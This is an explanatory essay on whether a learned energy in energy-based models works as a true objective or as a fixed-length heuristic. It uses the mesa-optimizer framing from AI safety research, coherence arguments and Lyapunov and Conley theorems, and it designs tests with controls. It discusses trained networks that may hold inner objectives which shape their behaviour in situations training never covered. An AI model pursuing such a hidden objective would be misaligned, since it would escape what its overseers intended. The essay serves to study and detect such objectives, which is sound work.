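# Testing whether a learned energy function acts as a goal or as a heuristic

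## What a learned energy is, and what it would mean for it to be a goal

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that scores candidate answers instead of computing an answer in one pass. Given a problem x and a candidate y, the network returns a number E(x, y), called the energy. Training aims to make the energy low for good candidates and higher for bad ones, and a separate procedure then searches for a low-energy candidate. The name comes from statistical physics, where a system is more likely to occupy a low-energy state than a high-energy one. An early example in machine learning is the Hopfield network, a set of symmetrically connected on/off units that update until they settle into a low-energy pattern. Researchers have recently trained energy functions to solve Sudoku puzzles, find shortest paths and predict the next word of a text.

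A model of this kind contains an explicit score, the energy, and a procedure that lowers it, so low energy may be the model's goal. Alternatively, the score may only push the candidate in a useful direction for as many steps as training used, and its lowest points may not affect where the candidate stops. The difference matters to AI safety researchers, who ask whether a trained network can have an objective of its own that keeps shaping its outputs in situations that training never covered.

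### From a score to an answer

Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, give an example of an energy that a person could write by hand. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each a condition on three true-or-false variables, and the task is to assign the variables so that every clause is satisfied. The energy of an assignment is the number of clauses it violates. Counting violations is quick, but under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, finding an assignment with zero energy takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Du and colleagues treat this difference as a reason to learn a function that checks solutions rather than one that produces them. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, reason the same way when they describe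 the energy as a verifier.

How a program finds a low-energy candidate depends on the kind of answer. With a handful of possible labels, it can compute the energy of each and take the lowest. When y is a list of real numbers, it can use descent:

y ← y − α·∂E/∂y

Here ∂E/∂y is the slope of the energy with respect to the candidate, and α, the step size, is positive. The program starts from an initial guess, often random noise, then repeatedly computes the slope and moves the candidate slightly downhill. Only y changes; the network's weights stay fixed. In some models y is the answer itself, while in others it is an internal state that a decoder turns into an answer. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the second kind for puzzles, in which the decoder turns the final state into a Sudoku grid or a path through a maze.

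If the steps were infinitely small, the energy could never rise, because it would change at the rate −(∂E/∂y)², which is zero or negative. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) states this guarantee for its own network. With steps of finite size, a candidate can overshoot a minimum and land at a higher energy, so Du and colleagues adjust the step size α at test time until the energy falls smoothly. The update leaves y unchanged only where the slope is zero, which includes peaks and saddle points as well as minima. A small disturbance can carry the candidate away from a peak or saddle point. An energy function may also have many minima. Dai and Du (2026) warn in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that descent may then miss the lowest one and that the initial guess can strongly affect the prediction.

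A noisy version of the update, Langevin dynamics, adds a random push at each step:

y ← y − α·∂E/∂y + √(2α)·ξ

where ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. This process does not come to rest. In the limit of small steps and long runs it visits candidates with probability proportional to exp(−E), so it favours low-energy candidates without staying at any one of them. Dai and Du point out that a finite step size biases these frequencies. Many designers are less interested in exact frequencies anyway, and use noise of a hand-picked strength to get a candidate out of a poor local minimum or to expose more of the energy during training. The developers of *OpenEBFM* (2026), a language-model design, dropped the noise because they found plain descent more stable in large-scale training. For a system that keeps the noise, "where it ends up" has to mean a region around a minimum.

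### How training shapes the energy

Training has to produce the energy from examples of solved problems, because nobody writes down the correct energy for a Sudoku grid or a sentence. The main training methods differ in what they constrain.

In the oldest approach to training, each update to the weights lowers the energy of a correct answer and raises the energy of some incorrect answers, called negatives. *ZeroPoint* (2026) describes two common versions. The negative log-likelihood loss raises the energy of every incorrect answer in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. The hinge loss raises only the energy of the lowest-energy incorrect answer, and stops once a chosen margin separates it from the correct one. A program can go through every answer when the set is small, but when answers are continuous it has to find negatives by sampling. A common shortcut is to start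 at the correct answers and take a few noisy descent steps. Dai and Du note that these samples stay near where they began, so training rarely reaches or corrects low-energy regions far from the data.

A different method supervises the result of the descent instead of the energy values. IREM (Du et al., 2022) starts from a random guess, takes N descent steps and measures the squared distance between the result and the correct answer. It then works backwards through the descent (backpropagation) to find weight changes that would shrink that distance. This requires second derivatives because each step already uses the slope of the energy. To save computation, Du and colleagues backpropagate through only the last step.

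This method's loss depends on where the candidate is after N steps, a weakness that bears directly on whether the energy is a goal. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the candidate may still be far from the minimum at that point, so running longer at test time may make the answer worse. To cover later parts of the path in training, they use a replay buffer, which stores candidates from earlier descents and reuses them as starting points. Gladstone and colleagues also use a replay buffer, and they randomly vary the step size and the number of steps during training. Chen and colleagues vary both as well, explicitly to keep the energy from depending on a single schedule. These measures are meant to make the energy useful beyond one particular descent path, but they do not guarantee that it will be.

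The remaining method supervises the slope of the energy. In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024) add random noise ε to a correct answer and train the network so that ∂E/∂y at the corrupted point equals ε. A descent step subtracts the slope, so it removes some of the noise and moves the candidate back towards the correct answer. Training needs no descent, which makes it faster and more stable. But it shapes the slope only at the corrupted points it samples. They say that the lowest point of the energy need not be the correct answer, so they add a contrastive loss, which compares the correct answer with corrupted versions of it.

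A low training loss can mean that the energy ranks the sampled candidates well, that N steps of descent end near the correct answer, or that the slopes around correct answers point the right way. None of these establishes where all the energy's minima are.

### Ranking, guiding and fixing the end state

An energy can do several jobs inside one system, and evidence that it does one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

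A learned energy can rank finished candidates. *ZeroPoint* uses its energy to choose from a given set of answers. Gladstone and colleagues run several descents from different random starts and keep the result with the lowest energy. Ranking depends only on the order of the candidates' energy values, regardless of how the system obtained the candidates.

A learned energy can guide updates. In this role, its slope at the states the candidate passes through matters much more than its values. *OpenEBFM* is designed so that the energy's slope moves an internal state for a number of steps, after which a separate function turns the state into a probability for each possible next word-piece. Whether the state gets near a minimum depends on the trained model. A network's updates also may not strictly follow the slope of its energy. *NRGPT* (2025), which presents an energy-based relative of the GPT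 language model, proves that the model's updates become gradient descent under certain circumstances, but adds that these circumstances do not necessarily give the best-performing models.

The minima of the learned energy can also determine where the process comes to rest. This requires that minima exist, that the updates lead to them from the system's starting states, and that the run is long enough to reach them.

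A change to an energy can affect one of these jobs without affecting the others. Multiplying an energy by two leaves the ranking of candidates and the position of every minimum unchanged, but it makes each descent step twice as long, so a run with a fixed number of steps may end somewhere else. An energy can also rank finished answers correctly but have misleading slopes between them, which makes it a poor guide for the descent. Chen and colleagues' model uses a single energy to guide the updates, to decide when to stop (when the slope has become small enough) and to pick among the endpoints of several runs. The stopping rule works only if the descent reaches places where the slope nearly vanishes, so this design relies on the energy to fix the end state in a way that a design with a set number of steps does not.

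### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for "those elements that score high according to some objective function", which the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on internal structure rather than behaviour, because any system's behaviour, even a brick's, can be described as optimizing something. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer ran the search and the cap runs none.

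They then distinguish two levels of optimization. The training procedure is an optimizer that searches over network weights, and its criterion is the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among outputs is its mesa-objective, or inner objective. The two objectives can differ because training selects networks that perform well on the training problems, and more than one inner objective may lead to good performance. In IREM, for instance, the base objective is the squared distance after N steps, while the candidate inner objective is low energy.

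An energy-based model with descent meets much of the definition by construction. It has a space of candidates, an objective that anyone can read off as a number (−E, so that low energy is a high score), and a loop that changes the candidate to improve the score. The programmers wrote the loop, and only the content of the energy comes from training. In an ordinary network, an investigator would first have to find out whether any of these parts exist. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a close parallel, Universal Planning Networks, in which gradient descent on plans is built in. They separate it from the case that concerns them most, in which training produces the search without programmers designing it.

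We can't tell from a system's construction whether its loop finds elements that score high, or whether it ends where it does because the score is high there. A loop can improve the score at every step, stop after the tenth, and leave the candidate at a point whose only distinction is that ten steps lead to it. The definition, read literally, might still cover such a loop. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

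### The goal reading and the heuristic reading

For a given problem x, the point where descent ends depends on the starting candidate, the step size and the number of steps. On the goal reading, the minima of the energy determine this endpoint, whatever route the system takes. The candidate should end at or near a minimum over a broad range of starts, step sizes and numbers of steps, and if a change in x moves the minimum, the endpoint should move with it. On the heuristic reading, the energy helps only under the usual start, step size and number of steps, and these together determine the endpoint.

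"By whatever route" needs some limits. No energy can determine where a run ends if it stops after one short step, and a large enough step size will move a candidate out of any smooth valley. If there are several minima, the one the system reaches may depend on where it starts, which is compatible with the goal reading as long as it reaches one of them. Both readings are also matters of degree. A minimum that attracts candidates from nearly everywhere supports the goal reading much better than one that attracts only those that start close to it, and a trained model could fit the goal reading on easy problems and the heuristic reading on hard ones.

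Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar contrast in the 2019 paper. They say that most organisms, such as plants, carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, while humans also run goal-directed search and so do things that are new from evolution's standpoint, such as building computers. They expect a system that computes its outputs from an objective to keep optimizing that objective when conditions change. A system whose learned energy is a goal should therefore behave differently under changed conditions from one whose learned energy is a heuristic.

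Both readings are about the energy, and neither is about being right. Task success means correctness by an outside standard, such as the rules of Sudoku. Suppose a trained energy has its lowest point at a grid with two sevens in one row, and descent arrives there from every start. The goal reading is then true and the puzzle is unsolved. With the hand-written 3-SAT energy this cannot happen at the global minimum, provided the problem has a solution, because energy zero and a correct assignment are the same thing by definition. A learned energy has no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues report that descent can settle at spurious minima, stable states that decode to wrong answers, and they add a term to their training loss that rewards convergence when the answer is correct and penalizes it when the answer is wrong. The opposite combination is possible as well: a system can give correct answers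 all day while the heuristic reading is true of it. (Whether a minimum over Sudoku grids would amount to a goal about the world is a separate matter again.)

### Two systems with the same answer

Two one-variable systems show the difference exactly. Both start at y = 0 and take 10 descent steps of size 0.3, and the correct answer is 3.

System A has the energy E = ½(y − 3)², which has its minimum at 3. Its slope is y − 3, so each step removes 30% of the remaining distance to 3, and after 10 steps the candidate is at 3·(1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 2.915. System B has the energy E = −0.972y, whose slope is −0.972 everywhere. Each step moves the candidate by 0.3 × 0.972 = 0.2916, and 10 steps bring it to 2.916.

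| Step | y in System A | Energy in System A | y in System B | Energy in System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 2.205 | 0.292 | −0.283 |
| 2 | 1.530 | 1.080 | 0.583 | −0.567 |
| 5 | 2.496 | 0.127 | 1.458 | −1.417 |
| 10 | 2.915 | 0.004 | 2.916 | −2.834 |

Both systems end near 2.92, and both lower their energy at every step. A user cannot tell them apart from their answers, even after checking that the energy always falls. Training through the descent would not separate them either, because the squared error after 10 steps is about 0.007 for both, and only very slightly lower for System B.

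But 3 is a property of the energy only in System A. In System B, a larger y always has lower energy, so the energy has no minimum. System B therefore fails Dai and Du's condition for energy minimization to define a prediction, which is that a minimum exists. It ends near 3 because it starts at zero and moves a distance set by the product of the slope, the step size and the number of steps.

Logs of the intermediate states would show System A slowing down as it nears 3 and System B moving at constant speed. This difference would settle the question for a system with one variable and a known formula. It is weaker evidence in a trained network with thousands of state variables, because steps also shrink on a plateau or near a saddle point, where there is no minimum.

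## The objection that any behaviour minimizes some function

An obvious objection to the goal reading is that, whatever a system does, someone can write down a function that its behaviour minimizes, so we learn nothing about the system by finding one. AI safety researchers have developed this point in arguments about utility functions, and mathematicians have developed it separately in theorems about systems that change over time.

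### A creature that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in reply to coherence arguments. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a standard example. Someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and will pay a tiny amount for each swap to a preferred fruit. After three swaps, this person holds the original fruit and has less money. According to coherence arguments, the only way to avoid all such losses is to maximize expected utility, which means giving every outcome a value and always choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. Some people inferred from this that a very capable AI would have to pursue goals. Shah answered that any behaviour is compatible with maximizing expected utility, including behaviour nobody would call goal-directed.

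He supposes that we know what an agent would do after every possible history h. Let the utility U(h, a) be 1 if a is the action the agent would take after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then receives a utility of 1 at every step, which is the maximum possible.

A creature that lies on the ground and twitches left or right once a second can produce eight different sequences in three seconds. If it twitches left, left, right, then a function U that gives one point for each twitch matching that sequence gives the creature 3 points and any other sequence at most 2, so the creature maximizes U perfectly. A function built the same way would fit any of the other seven sequences equally well. Knowing only that the creature maximizes one of these eight functions therefore doesn't rule out any sequence.

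The recipe has to change if the creature's actions affect its lifespan. Plugging itself into a charger might lose one point now and gain hundreds later, so a maximizer of U would do it even though the creature would not. Setting the utility to 0 forever after the first mismatch fixes this. Shah also distinguishes this creature from one that tries to twitch as much as possible. The second might gather resources to keep itself going, which motors connected to a random number generator would not do, and he agrees that a very intelligent version of it would be dangerous.

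Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed AI systems, and argues only that the mathematics of expected utility cannot establish that they will. He also expects an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. A learned energy is explicitly represented, which seems to favour goal-directed behaviour, but a system with an explicit energy may not minimize it. System B never does, because its energy, though about as simple as a function can be, has no minimum.

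### Functions built from the motion itself

Mathematicians have proved similar results with ordinary functions of a system's current state, so the objection does not rely only on utility functions over whole histories.

A Lyapunov function is a function of a system's state that never rises as the system moves. It is usually zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else. An engineer who finds one that strictly falls along every path has proved, without solving the equations of motion, that paths starting near the resting point approach it. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) surveys the converse theorems, which prove that if a system settles, such a function exists.

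These theorems require asymptotic stability: paths that start near the resting point stay near it and eventually approach it. Massera proved that if the law of motion is continuously differentiable and does not change over time, asymptotic stability guarantees a continuously differentiable Lyapunov function. In the 1950s, he and Kurzweil each showed that a merely continuous law of motion guarantees an infinitely differentiable one if every path approaches the resting point within a bound that depends only on its initial distance and the elapsed time. A discrete version covers updates that move in finite steps, as descent does. If the update is continuous and satisfies the same kind of bound, every step reduces some smooth function to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its previous value. Kellett notes that a system whose paths only stay near the resting point may have no Lyapunov function that depends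 on the state alone.

Massera defined his function's value at a state by following the system from that state forever and adding up a suitable measure of its distance from the resting point along the way. As the system moves, less of the path is left to add up, so the total falls.

A program that repeatedly replaces y with 0.7y + 0.9 makes exactly the same moves as System A, since y − 0.3(y − 3) equals 0.7y + 0.9, but it contains no energy and computes no slope. The squared distances of y from 3, summed over the current step and all future ones, equal (y − 3)²/0.51, which falls at every step and has its minimum at 3. A researcher could present this sum as the program's energy. However, this invented function is nearly four times System A's energy, and |y − 3| and (y − 3)⁴ also fall at every step and have their minimum at 3, so they would work equally well.

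Systems with more variables allow more choice. For linear systems, Lyapunov proved that any positive definite quadratic function can be the rate of fall, and each choice gives a different Lyapunov function. *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data* (2016) recounts a similar theorem by Bhatia for nonlinear systems that approach their resting point exponentially fast. For these systems, one can choose the rate of fall at each state, and a Lyapunov function with those rates exists if the choice meets certain conditions.

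So stability cannot show that one particular energy is the goal, or even that the trained energy always decreases as the system runs. Suppose the program above had the learned energy ½(y − 2)². Starting from 0, the program would lower this energy for three steps, pass 2, and then raise it on the way to 3. The program would still be stable and have a Lyapunov function, but the trained energy wouldn't be one. This could happen in a real network whose updates only roughly follow the slope of its energy, which is possible in designs such as *NRGPT*.

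Conley's theorem does without stability altogether. Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman (2026), in *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions*, state its conditions. The states must form a compact metric space, such as a closed and bounded region of ordinary space. The motion must be either a continuous flow, which runs smoothly forwards and backwards in time, or a homeomorphism, which is a continuous step with a continuous inverse. There is then a continuous function that stays constant along the chain recurrent part of the motion and strictly falls along every other path. A state is chain recurrent if the system can get back to it by following its own motion with a finite number of small jumps added, however small we require the jumps to be. (For a flow, the stretches between jumps must also last as long as we like.)

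Conley also built his function from the motion. He paired each attractor with its repeller, the set of states whose paths never approach that attractor. He scored every state between 0 and 1 by its distance from the attractor relative to the repeller. He then replaced each score with the highest score on the state's future path, so that the score cannot rise along a path. A weighted average over the future path makes the score strictly decrease along paths from the repeller to the attractor, and a weighted sum over all the attractors gives the final function.

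Later work relaxed the conditions. Razvan, in *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, credits Hurley with the extension to noncompact spaces. *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions for semiflows on separable metric spaces* (2011) covers motions that may only run forwards in time. Liu (2007), in *The random case of Conley's theorem*, proves a version for random systems, so adding noise to descent does not avoid the objection. However, the theorem is uninformative for some systems. If every state is chain recurrent, as when a point moves steadily round a circle, the function it guarantees is constant along every path and does not even look like a goal.

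### Two ways for the claim to be empty

Applied to a learned energy, the objection takes two forms.

A researcher may invent the function after seeing the result. System B ended at 2.916 after ten steps. The function (y − 2.916)² falls at each step and reaches zero at the last, so anyone who saw only the run and the function would think that System B had been looking for 2.916. One commenter on Shah's argument calls such a function the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

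Alternatively, the function may be known in advance but also define the update. Descent lowers E by design, at least when the steps are small, so observing that E falls only confirms that the code works. This observation doesn't distinguish System A from System B, because it holds for both.

This second problem also affects systems whose designers didn't program the descent, so discovering descent on E in such a system would be less informative than it sounds. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) considers rules that update a list of numbers and thereby lower some loss. It shows that in continuous time, every such update equals −M⁻¹ times the slope of the loss, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix. M defines a metric, a way of measuring distance, and the update is steepest descent in that metric. For finite steps, the same holds if the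 loss is smooth and the steps are small enough. If the loss sometimes rises but is always lower after some fixed stretch of time, its average over that stretch falls continuously, and the result applies to the average.

A spiral shows how permissive this is. Let E = ½(a² + b²), a bowl with its minimum at the origin, and let the state (a, b) move with velocity (−a + 5b, −5a − b). The state circles the origin quickly and drifts inwards slowly. It moves nearly sideways, at about 79° to the direction of steepest descent, but E still falls, so the motion is steepest descent in some metric. That metric is badly distorted. By Shoji and colleagues' formula, its largest eigenvalue is at least 102 times its smallest, whereas the two are equal for plain descent.

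Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, draw the practical consequence for neuroscience, where researchers often propose that the brain performs gradient descent on some cost. A single cost function allows infinitely many paths, one for each metric, so such a proposal predicts little unless it also specifies the metric. In the paper's simplest example, a quantity x starts at 2 and descends the cost (x − 1)². Descending the same cost with respect to √x gives a different path. When x has reached 1.61 on the first path, it has reached 1.07 on the second, though both paths end at 1.

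Being free to choose the metric makes "it descends E" an empty claim, but it weakens "it ends at a minimum of E" much less, because changing the metric changes the route and leaves every minimum where it was. The goal reading is about endpoints, so it relies on the second claim. If the energy has several minima, though, the metric may determine which one the system reaches.

### Naming the function first

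The natural first reply is to require the researcher to name the function before the test. This rules out (y − 2.916)², which nobody would have chosen without knowing where the run ended. It also rules out Shah's utility function for the twitching creature, which nobody can write down until they know how the creature twitches. A learned energy meets the requirement automatically, because the network's weights define it and anyone can compute it before the run.

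Besides naming the function, the researcher has to get it from somewhere other than the runs it is supposed to explain and attach a prediction that could fail, such as "every run will end within 0.1 of 3". The prediction is needed because "System B lowers E" comes true every time, even though System B's energy was there from the beginning. The separate source is needed because a researcher with access to a program could otherwise simulate its runs privately, apply Massera's recipe and announce the resulting function before the official test. The announcement would be correct because the researcher had already seen the outcome.

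If the prediction concerns the route, the researcher must also specify the metric. Surace and colleagues point out that once the metric is known, one can check systematically whether a motion is a gradient. For ordinary distances and two variables, the rate at which a's velocity changes with b must equal the rate at which b's velocity changes with a. In the spiral these rates are 5 and −5, so the spiral is not ordinary gradient descent on E or any other function.

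### Outcomes instead of histories

Shah's utility function depends on the entire history, so another reply is to allow only functions that depend only on the outcome. In an energy-based model, the outcome is the final candidate y for a problem x. The function could then depend on x and y, but not on the starting point, the intermediate candidates or the number of steps.

This restriction excludes the twitching creature if the creature keeps returning to the same few postures. No function of posture can then fall at every twitch, because the function must return to its earlier value when the creature returns to an earlier posture. For the same reason, no ranking of fruit fits a person who keeps paying to swap apples for pears, pears for quinces, and quinces for apples.

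Shah accepts that utility maximization is a stronger claim when the outcomes are snapshots of the world, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would take this form. People's preferences often don't. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions a traveller who pays to get to Paris and then pays to get back. Judged by location alone, the traveller has paid to end up back at the start, but the traveller wanted the trip. The distinction matters less for a Sudoku solver, whose users care about the grid, not how the solver reached it.

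Ruling out functions of histories does almost nothing to answer the dynamical version of the objection, though, because the functions that Massera and Conley constructed for time-independent systems depend only on the current state. The restriction still allows (y − 3)²/0.51 and all functions like it.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, returned to the restriction in a later comment on Shah's argument. He says the case for dangerous goal-directed AI has two parts: showing that outcomes are what matters to the agent, and then inferring that a highly competent agent will do alarming things to achieve them. Coherence arguments don't establish the first part, which needs other support, such as evidence from how developers train their systems. He gives the example of a class of students on a pretend stock market who don't care about ending with money and only want prices to match their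 favourite numbers for a moment. They would pass up easy profits without violating any theorem. Another commenter replied that these students would soon run out of money and leave the market to coherent traders.

When an energy is trained through N steps of descent, the loss depends only on the result, not on the steps that led to it. That makes this training look like the kind of fact Byrnes asks for, but System A and System B would get almost the same loss, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

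### New conditions and shorter explanations

The function (y − 2.916)² fails as soon as System B takes an eleventh step, which moves y to 3.208 and raises the function from 0 to 0.085. Someone could repair it by adding a step counter and claiming that the system aimed to be at 2.916 on step 10 and at 3.208 on step 11. Every new observation would then need a new clause. Asking for predictions under untried conditions exposes this patching, but we also need a reason to reject a function that someone has patched until it fits everything.

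In his response to Shah, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every behaviour maximizes some utility function, but proposes that describing a system as a maximizer is a good idea when it is the more efficient way to predict the system. Sometimes "more efficient" means less work. For example, it is far easier to guess a chess program's next move by thinking about what would win than by executing its code by hand. Fernandez also gives a stricter version, in which the shortest program that predicts the behaviour must model the system as a maximizer. The twitching robot fails this standard, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it perfectly and is much shorter than one that models the world and picks whichever action has exactly the consequences that twitching has. The choice of programming language changes such comparisons by at most a constant.

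The test gives the expected results for Systems A and B. The description "it ends near 3" holds for System A from any start and with any step size below 2, as long as the run is long enough. Describing System B by a target requires a new target whenever the start, the step size or the number of steps changes, while a single formula for the distance it moves covers every case.

A trained network is harder to judge because its energy may depend on millions of weights, so "it goes to a minimum of E" is not a short description. But the mechanical description includes the same energy, plus the starting point, the step size and the number of steps. The goal description is shorter if it predicts the endpoint without these. This is a real advantage only if the researcher can find the minimum without running the system's own descent, since otherwise the prediction is just a simulation of the run.

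Shah replied that Fernandez's proposal is partly about the observer. Many of Shah's relatives do best by treating their laptops as if they were pursuing goals, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. His objection seems right when the standard is ease of prediction, which depends on what the observer knows. The shortest-program standard avoids this problem, but there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Numerical measures of goal-directedness are attempts to make such comparisons practical.

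### Looking inside the system

One of Grace's two complaints about Shah's argument is that it addresses logical possibility when the useful question is about probability. A hypothesis can be compatible with every behaviour and still make some behaviours much likelier than others. This suggests that an observation of a learned energy supports the goal reading over the heuristic reading only if it is likelier on the goal reading. A fall in energy is about equally likely on both, so it is no evidence for either. If a certain endpoint has a 90% chance on the goal reading and a 10% chance on the heuristic reading, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the goal reading by nine.

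She also objects that behaviour an outsider can rationalize may still conflict with what is going on inside. She names the twitching creature Alex and supposes that it has actual preferences. If these don't favour exactly this series of twitches, and Alex can notice the conflict and correct it, its behaviour will change, even though some utility function fitted the old behaviour perfectly. She then imagines two couples in parked cars. The first couple are happy to sit there. The second are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we should expect the second couple to drive off eventually.

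The two example systems are like these cars. Both systems stop at almost the same place, but by then the slope in System A has nearly vanished, while System B is still on a slope as steep as at the start and is at rest only because the program has stopped running.

The comparison is limited because a network with fixed weights cannot revise its own energy function during a run. AI Impacts lists the conditions under which the risk of losses would push an entity towards coherence, including the ability to detect the inconsistency and to change its own preferences. In an energy-based model, only the training procedure or the developers can do that.

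Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, objected that Grace's reply relies on internal preferences that nobody has properly defined for real systems. He says she comes closest in a footnote, which defines a preference roughly as whatever tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances, but this still defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo compares maximizing expected utility with the health points of characters in a game. One can prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but someone who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would badly misunderstand livers.

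An energy-based model escapes part of Ngo's objection because its internal quantity is well defined. Anyone can compute E for any candidate, or alter E and see what changes. But being able to compute a quantity doesn't make it a preference. A researcher could count the rule conflicts in successive states of a network that has no energy function, and a falling count would not show that the network uses the count. The footnote that Ngo finds too behavioural is useful here because it describes an experiment. If the energy favours certain outcomes, it should still favour them when the circumstances change.

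### What a test has to do

A test answers the objection only if some possible result would count against the goal reading. Before the run, the researcher freezes the weights so that the energy function is fixed, and states how close to a minimum the run must end to count as a success. The researcher finds the minima by a method other than the descent under test, then changes something that the usual runs held constant, choosing a change for which the heuristic reading predicts a different endpoint. If the run misses, that counts against the goal reading, and nobody may repair the claim afterwards with a new function, a new metric or a step counter.

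A critic could still say that a pass is true by construction, since mathematically, if an energy has a minimum, descent from nearby will reach it when the steps are small enough. But nobody programmed a trained energy to have minima, decided how far away a candidate can start and still reach one, or ensured that the number of steps is enough. Training might have produced something like System A or something like System B, and a test can find out which.

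No test fully answers the objection. Passing a test does not show that a system minimizes E rather than another function with the same minima. For example, System A's endpoint fits (y − 3)⁴ as well as ½(y − 3)². Distinguishing energies that share a minimum but differ in shape requires a change that would move their minima differently. A finite set of tests also cannot exclude a rule over whole histories that agrees with every result so far and differs on the next one. Fernandez's standard gives a reason to prefer the simpler claim, but that reason depends on a view of what makes a good explanation, and someone who doesn't accept it can keep inventing functions.

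## Setting up the test: rival explanations, controls and scoring

Before the first run, a researcher needs a list of the other explanations for a run that ends at the predicted minimum.

### Rivals to the goal reading

The energy may only rank candidates that another part of the system produces. Good ranking is fairly easy to demonstrate. When Chen and colleagues ran their Sudoku model several times on each puzzle, choosing the endpoint with the lowest energy gave the right grid almost as often as choosing by comparison with the known solution. But an energy could rank endpoints this well even if they were not minima of the energy.

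The model may also have learned a route of fixed length, as in System B. Or the first guess may already contain the answer, as can happen when a system starts from a stored solution to a similar problem. Even a starting state that contains nothing about the particular problem may explain the success, if it puts every run in a region where almost any update leads to a good answer. And in a model whose descent changes an internal state, the decoder may turn such a wide range of states into the same correct grid that it hardly matters where the descent stops.

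Sun, Harn and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Warmed Energy-Based Reasoning*, measured how much the start contributes. They took the diffusion-trained energy model of Du and colleagues, left it unmodified, and had it decide which pairs of points in a 12-point random graph are connected by some path. Their score averages the model's accuracy on connected and unconnected pairs. From a noise start, the model scored about 75%. They then started it from other states, with fewer refinement steps:

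| Starting state | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions of similar graphs | +22.4 |
| The best single number, repeated in every cell | +7.9 |
| Random numbers, different for each graph | −1.5 to −3.1 |
| Correct solutions, shuffled among the graphs | −12.8 |

The constant start helps because it is slightly negative, which offsets the model's tendency to label about half of the unconnected pairs as connected. The 35-point gap between matched and shuffled solutions must come from the content of the first guess, since the same energy refined both. Sun and colleagues used one set of 1,000 graphs and did not repeat these comparisons over several random seeds, but the gap is much larger than the 0.13-point spread they measured between seeds in ordinary runs. The start strongly influenced the endpoint in these shortened runs, though a longer descent might have reduced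 that influence.

Each explanation makes predictions for the three tests:

| Explanation | Disturb the state or the start | Change the constraints | Run more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reading | Ends at a minimum again | Ends at a minimum of the new energy | Stays at the minimum |
| The energy only ranks | Descent does not repair the candidate | Picks differently among the same candidates | No gain, though more candidates would help |
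| Route of fixed length | Endpoint shifts about as far as the start did | Succeeds only if a full run follows the change | Overshoots |
| First guess contains the answer | Fails from an unrelated guess | Keeps the old answer | Little change |
| Usual starting state does the work | Fails from unusual starts | Succeeds from the usual start, fails if the change comes mid-run | No definite prediction |
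| Decoder does the work | Same answer from different final states | Answer follows the decoder's input, whatever the energy | Same answer, even if the state keeps moving |

Running more steps cannot separate all of these explanations, because an answer that stays the same is equally consistent with an energy function that acts as a goal, a good first guess and a powerful decoder. More than one explanation can also be true, since a system might start close to the answer and use real descent for the last stretch. Predictions should therefore be distances and success rates where possible, because a pass or fail result would hide such mixtures.

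The minima in the table's first row must also be those of a particular energy function, because Du and colleagues' model uses several in sequence during a single solution. The last is the natural choice, since it is the one in use when the run ends.

### Controls

One control is a matched model with no energy function, in which a network computes the next state directly. It should have about the same size, training data, noise and stopping rule as the energy-based model. Such a model can have its own attractors, so it may well return to an answer after a disturbance. If it returns as often as the energy-based model does, returning is not evidence that the energy is responsible. Chen and colleagues trained a control like this, and it solved far fewer Sudoku puzzles than the energy-based model.

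Other controls leave the trained weights alone and change only what the energy does during a run.

- Reversing the sign makes the system add the slope instead of subtracting it. If the answers survive, the first guess or the decoder is producing them. If they fail, the direction of the slope matters, but the minima may not: from the usual start, reversal sends System A to −38.4 and System B to −2.9.
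- Shuffling the slope's components among the state variables keeps the length of each step and scrambles its direction. It shows whether the system needs the energy's guidance or only needs to keep moving.
- Swapping in the energy for a different problem, while the start and the decoder stay the same, shows which problem the system then answers. If it still answers the original one, the answer is coming from somewhere else.

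If the system also ranks finished candidates by energy, the ranking should keep the original energy, so that these controls affect only the descent.

The researcher can also record the updates from an ordinary run and add them to a different starting state, without recomputing the slope. The difference between where this replay ends and where live descent from the same state ends shows how much the system corrects for its current state. Starting from −1, System A ends at 1.915 in the replay and 2.887 in live descent. For System B, both runs end at 1.916.

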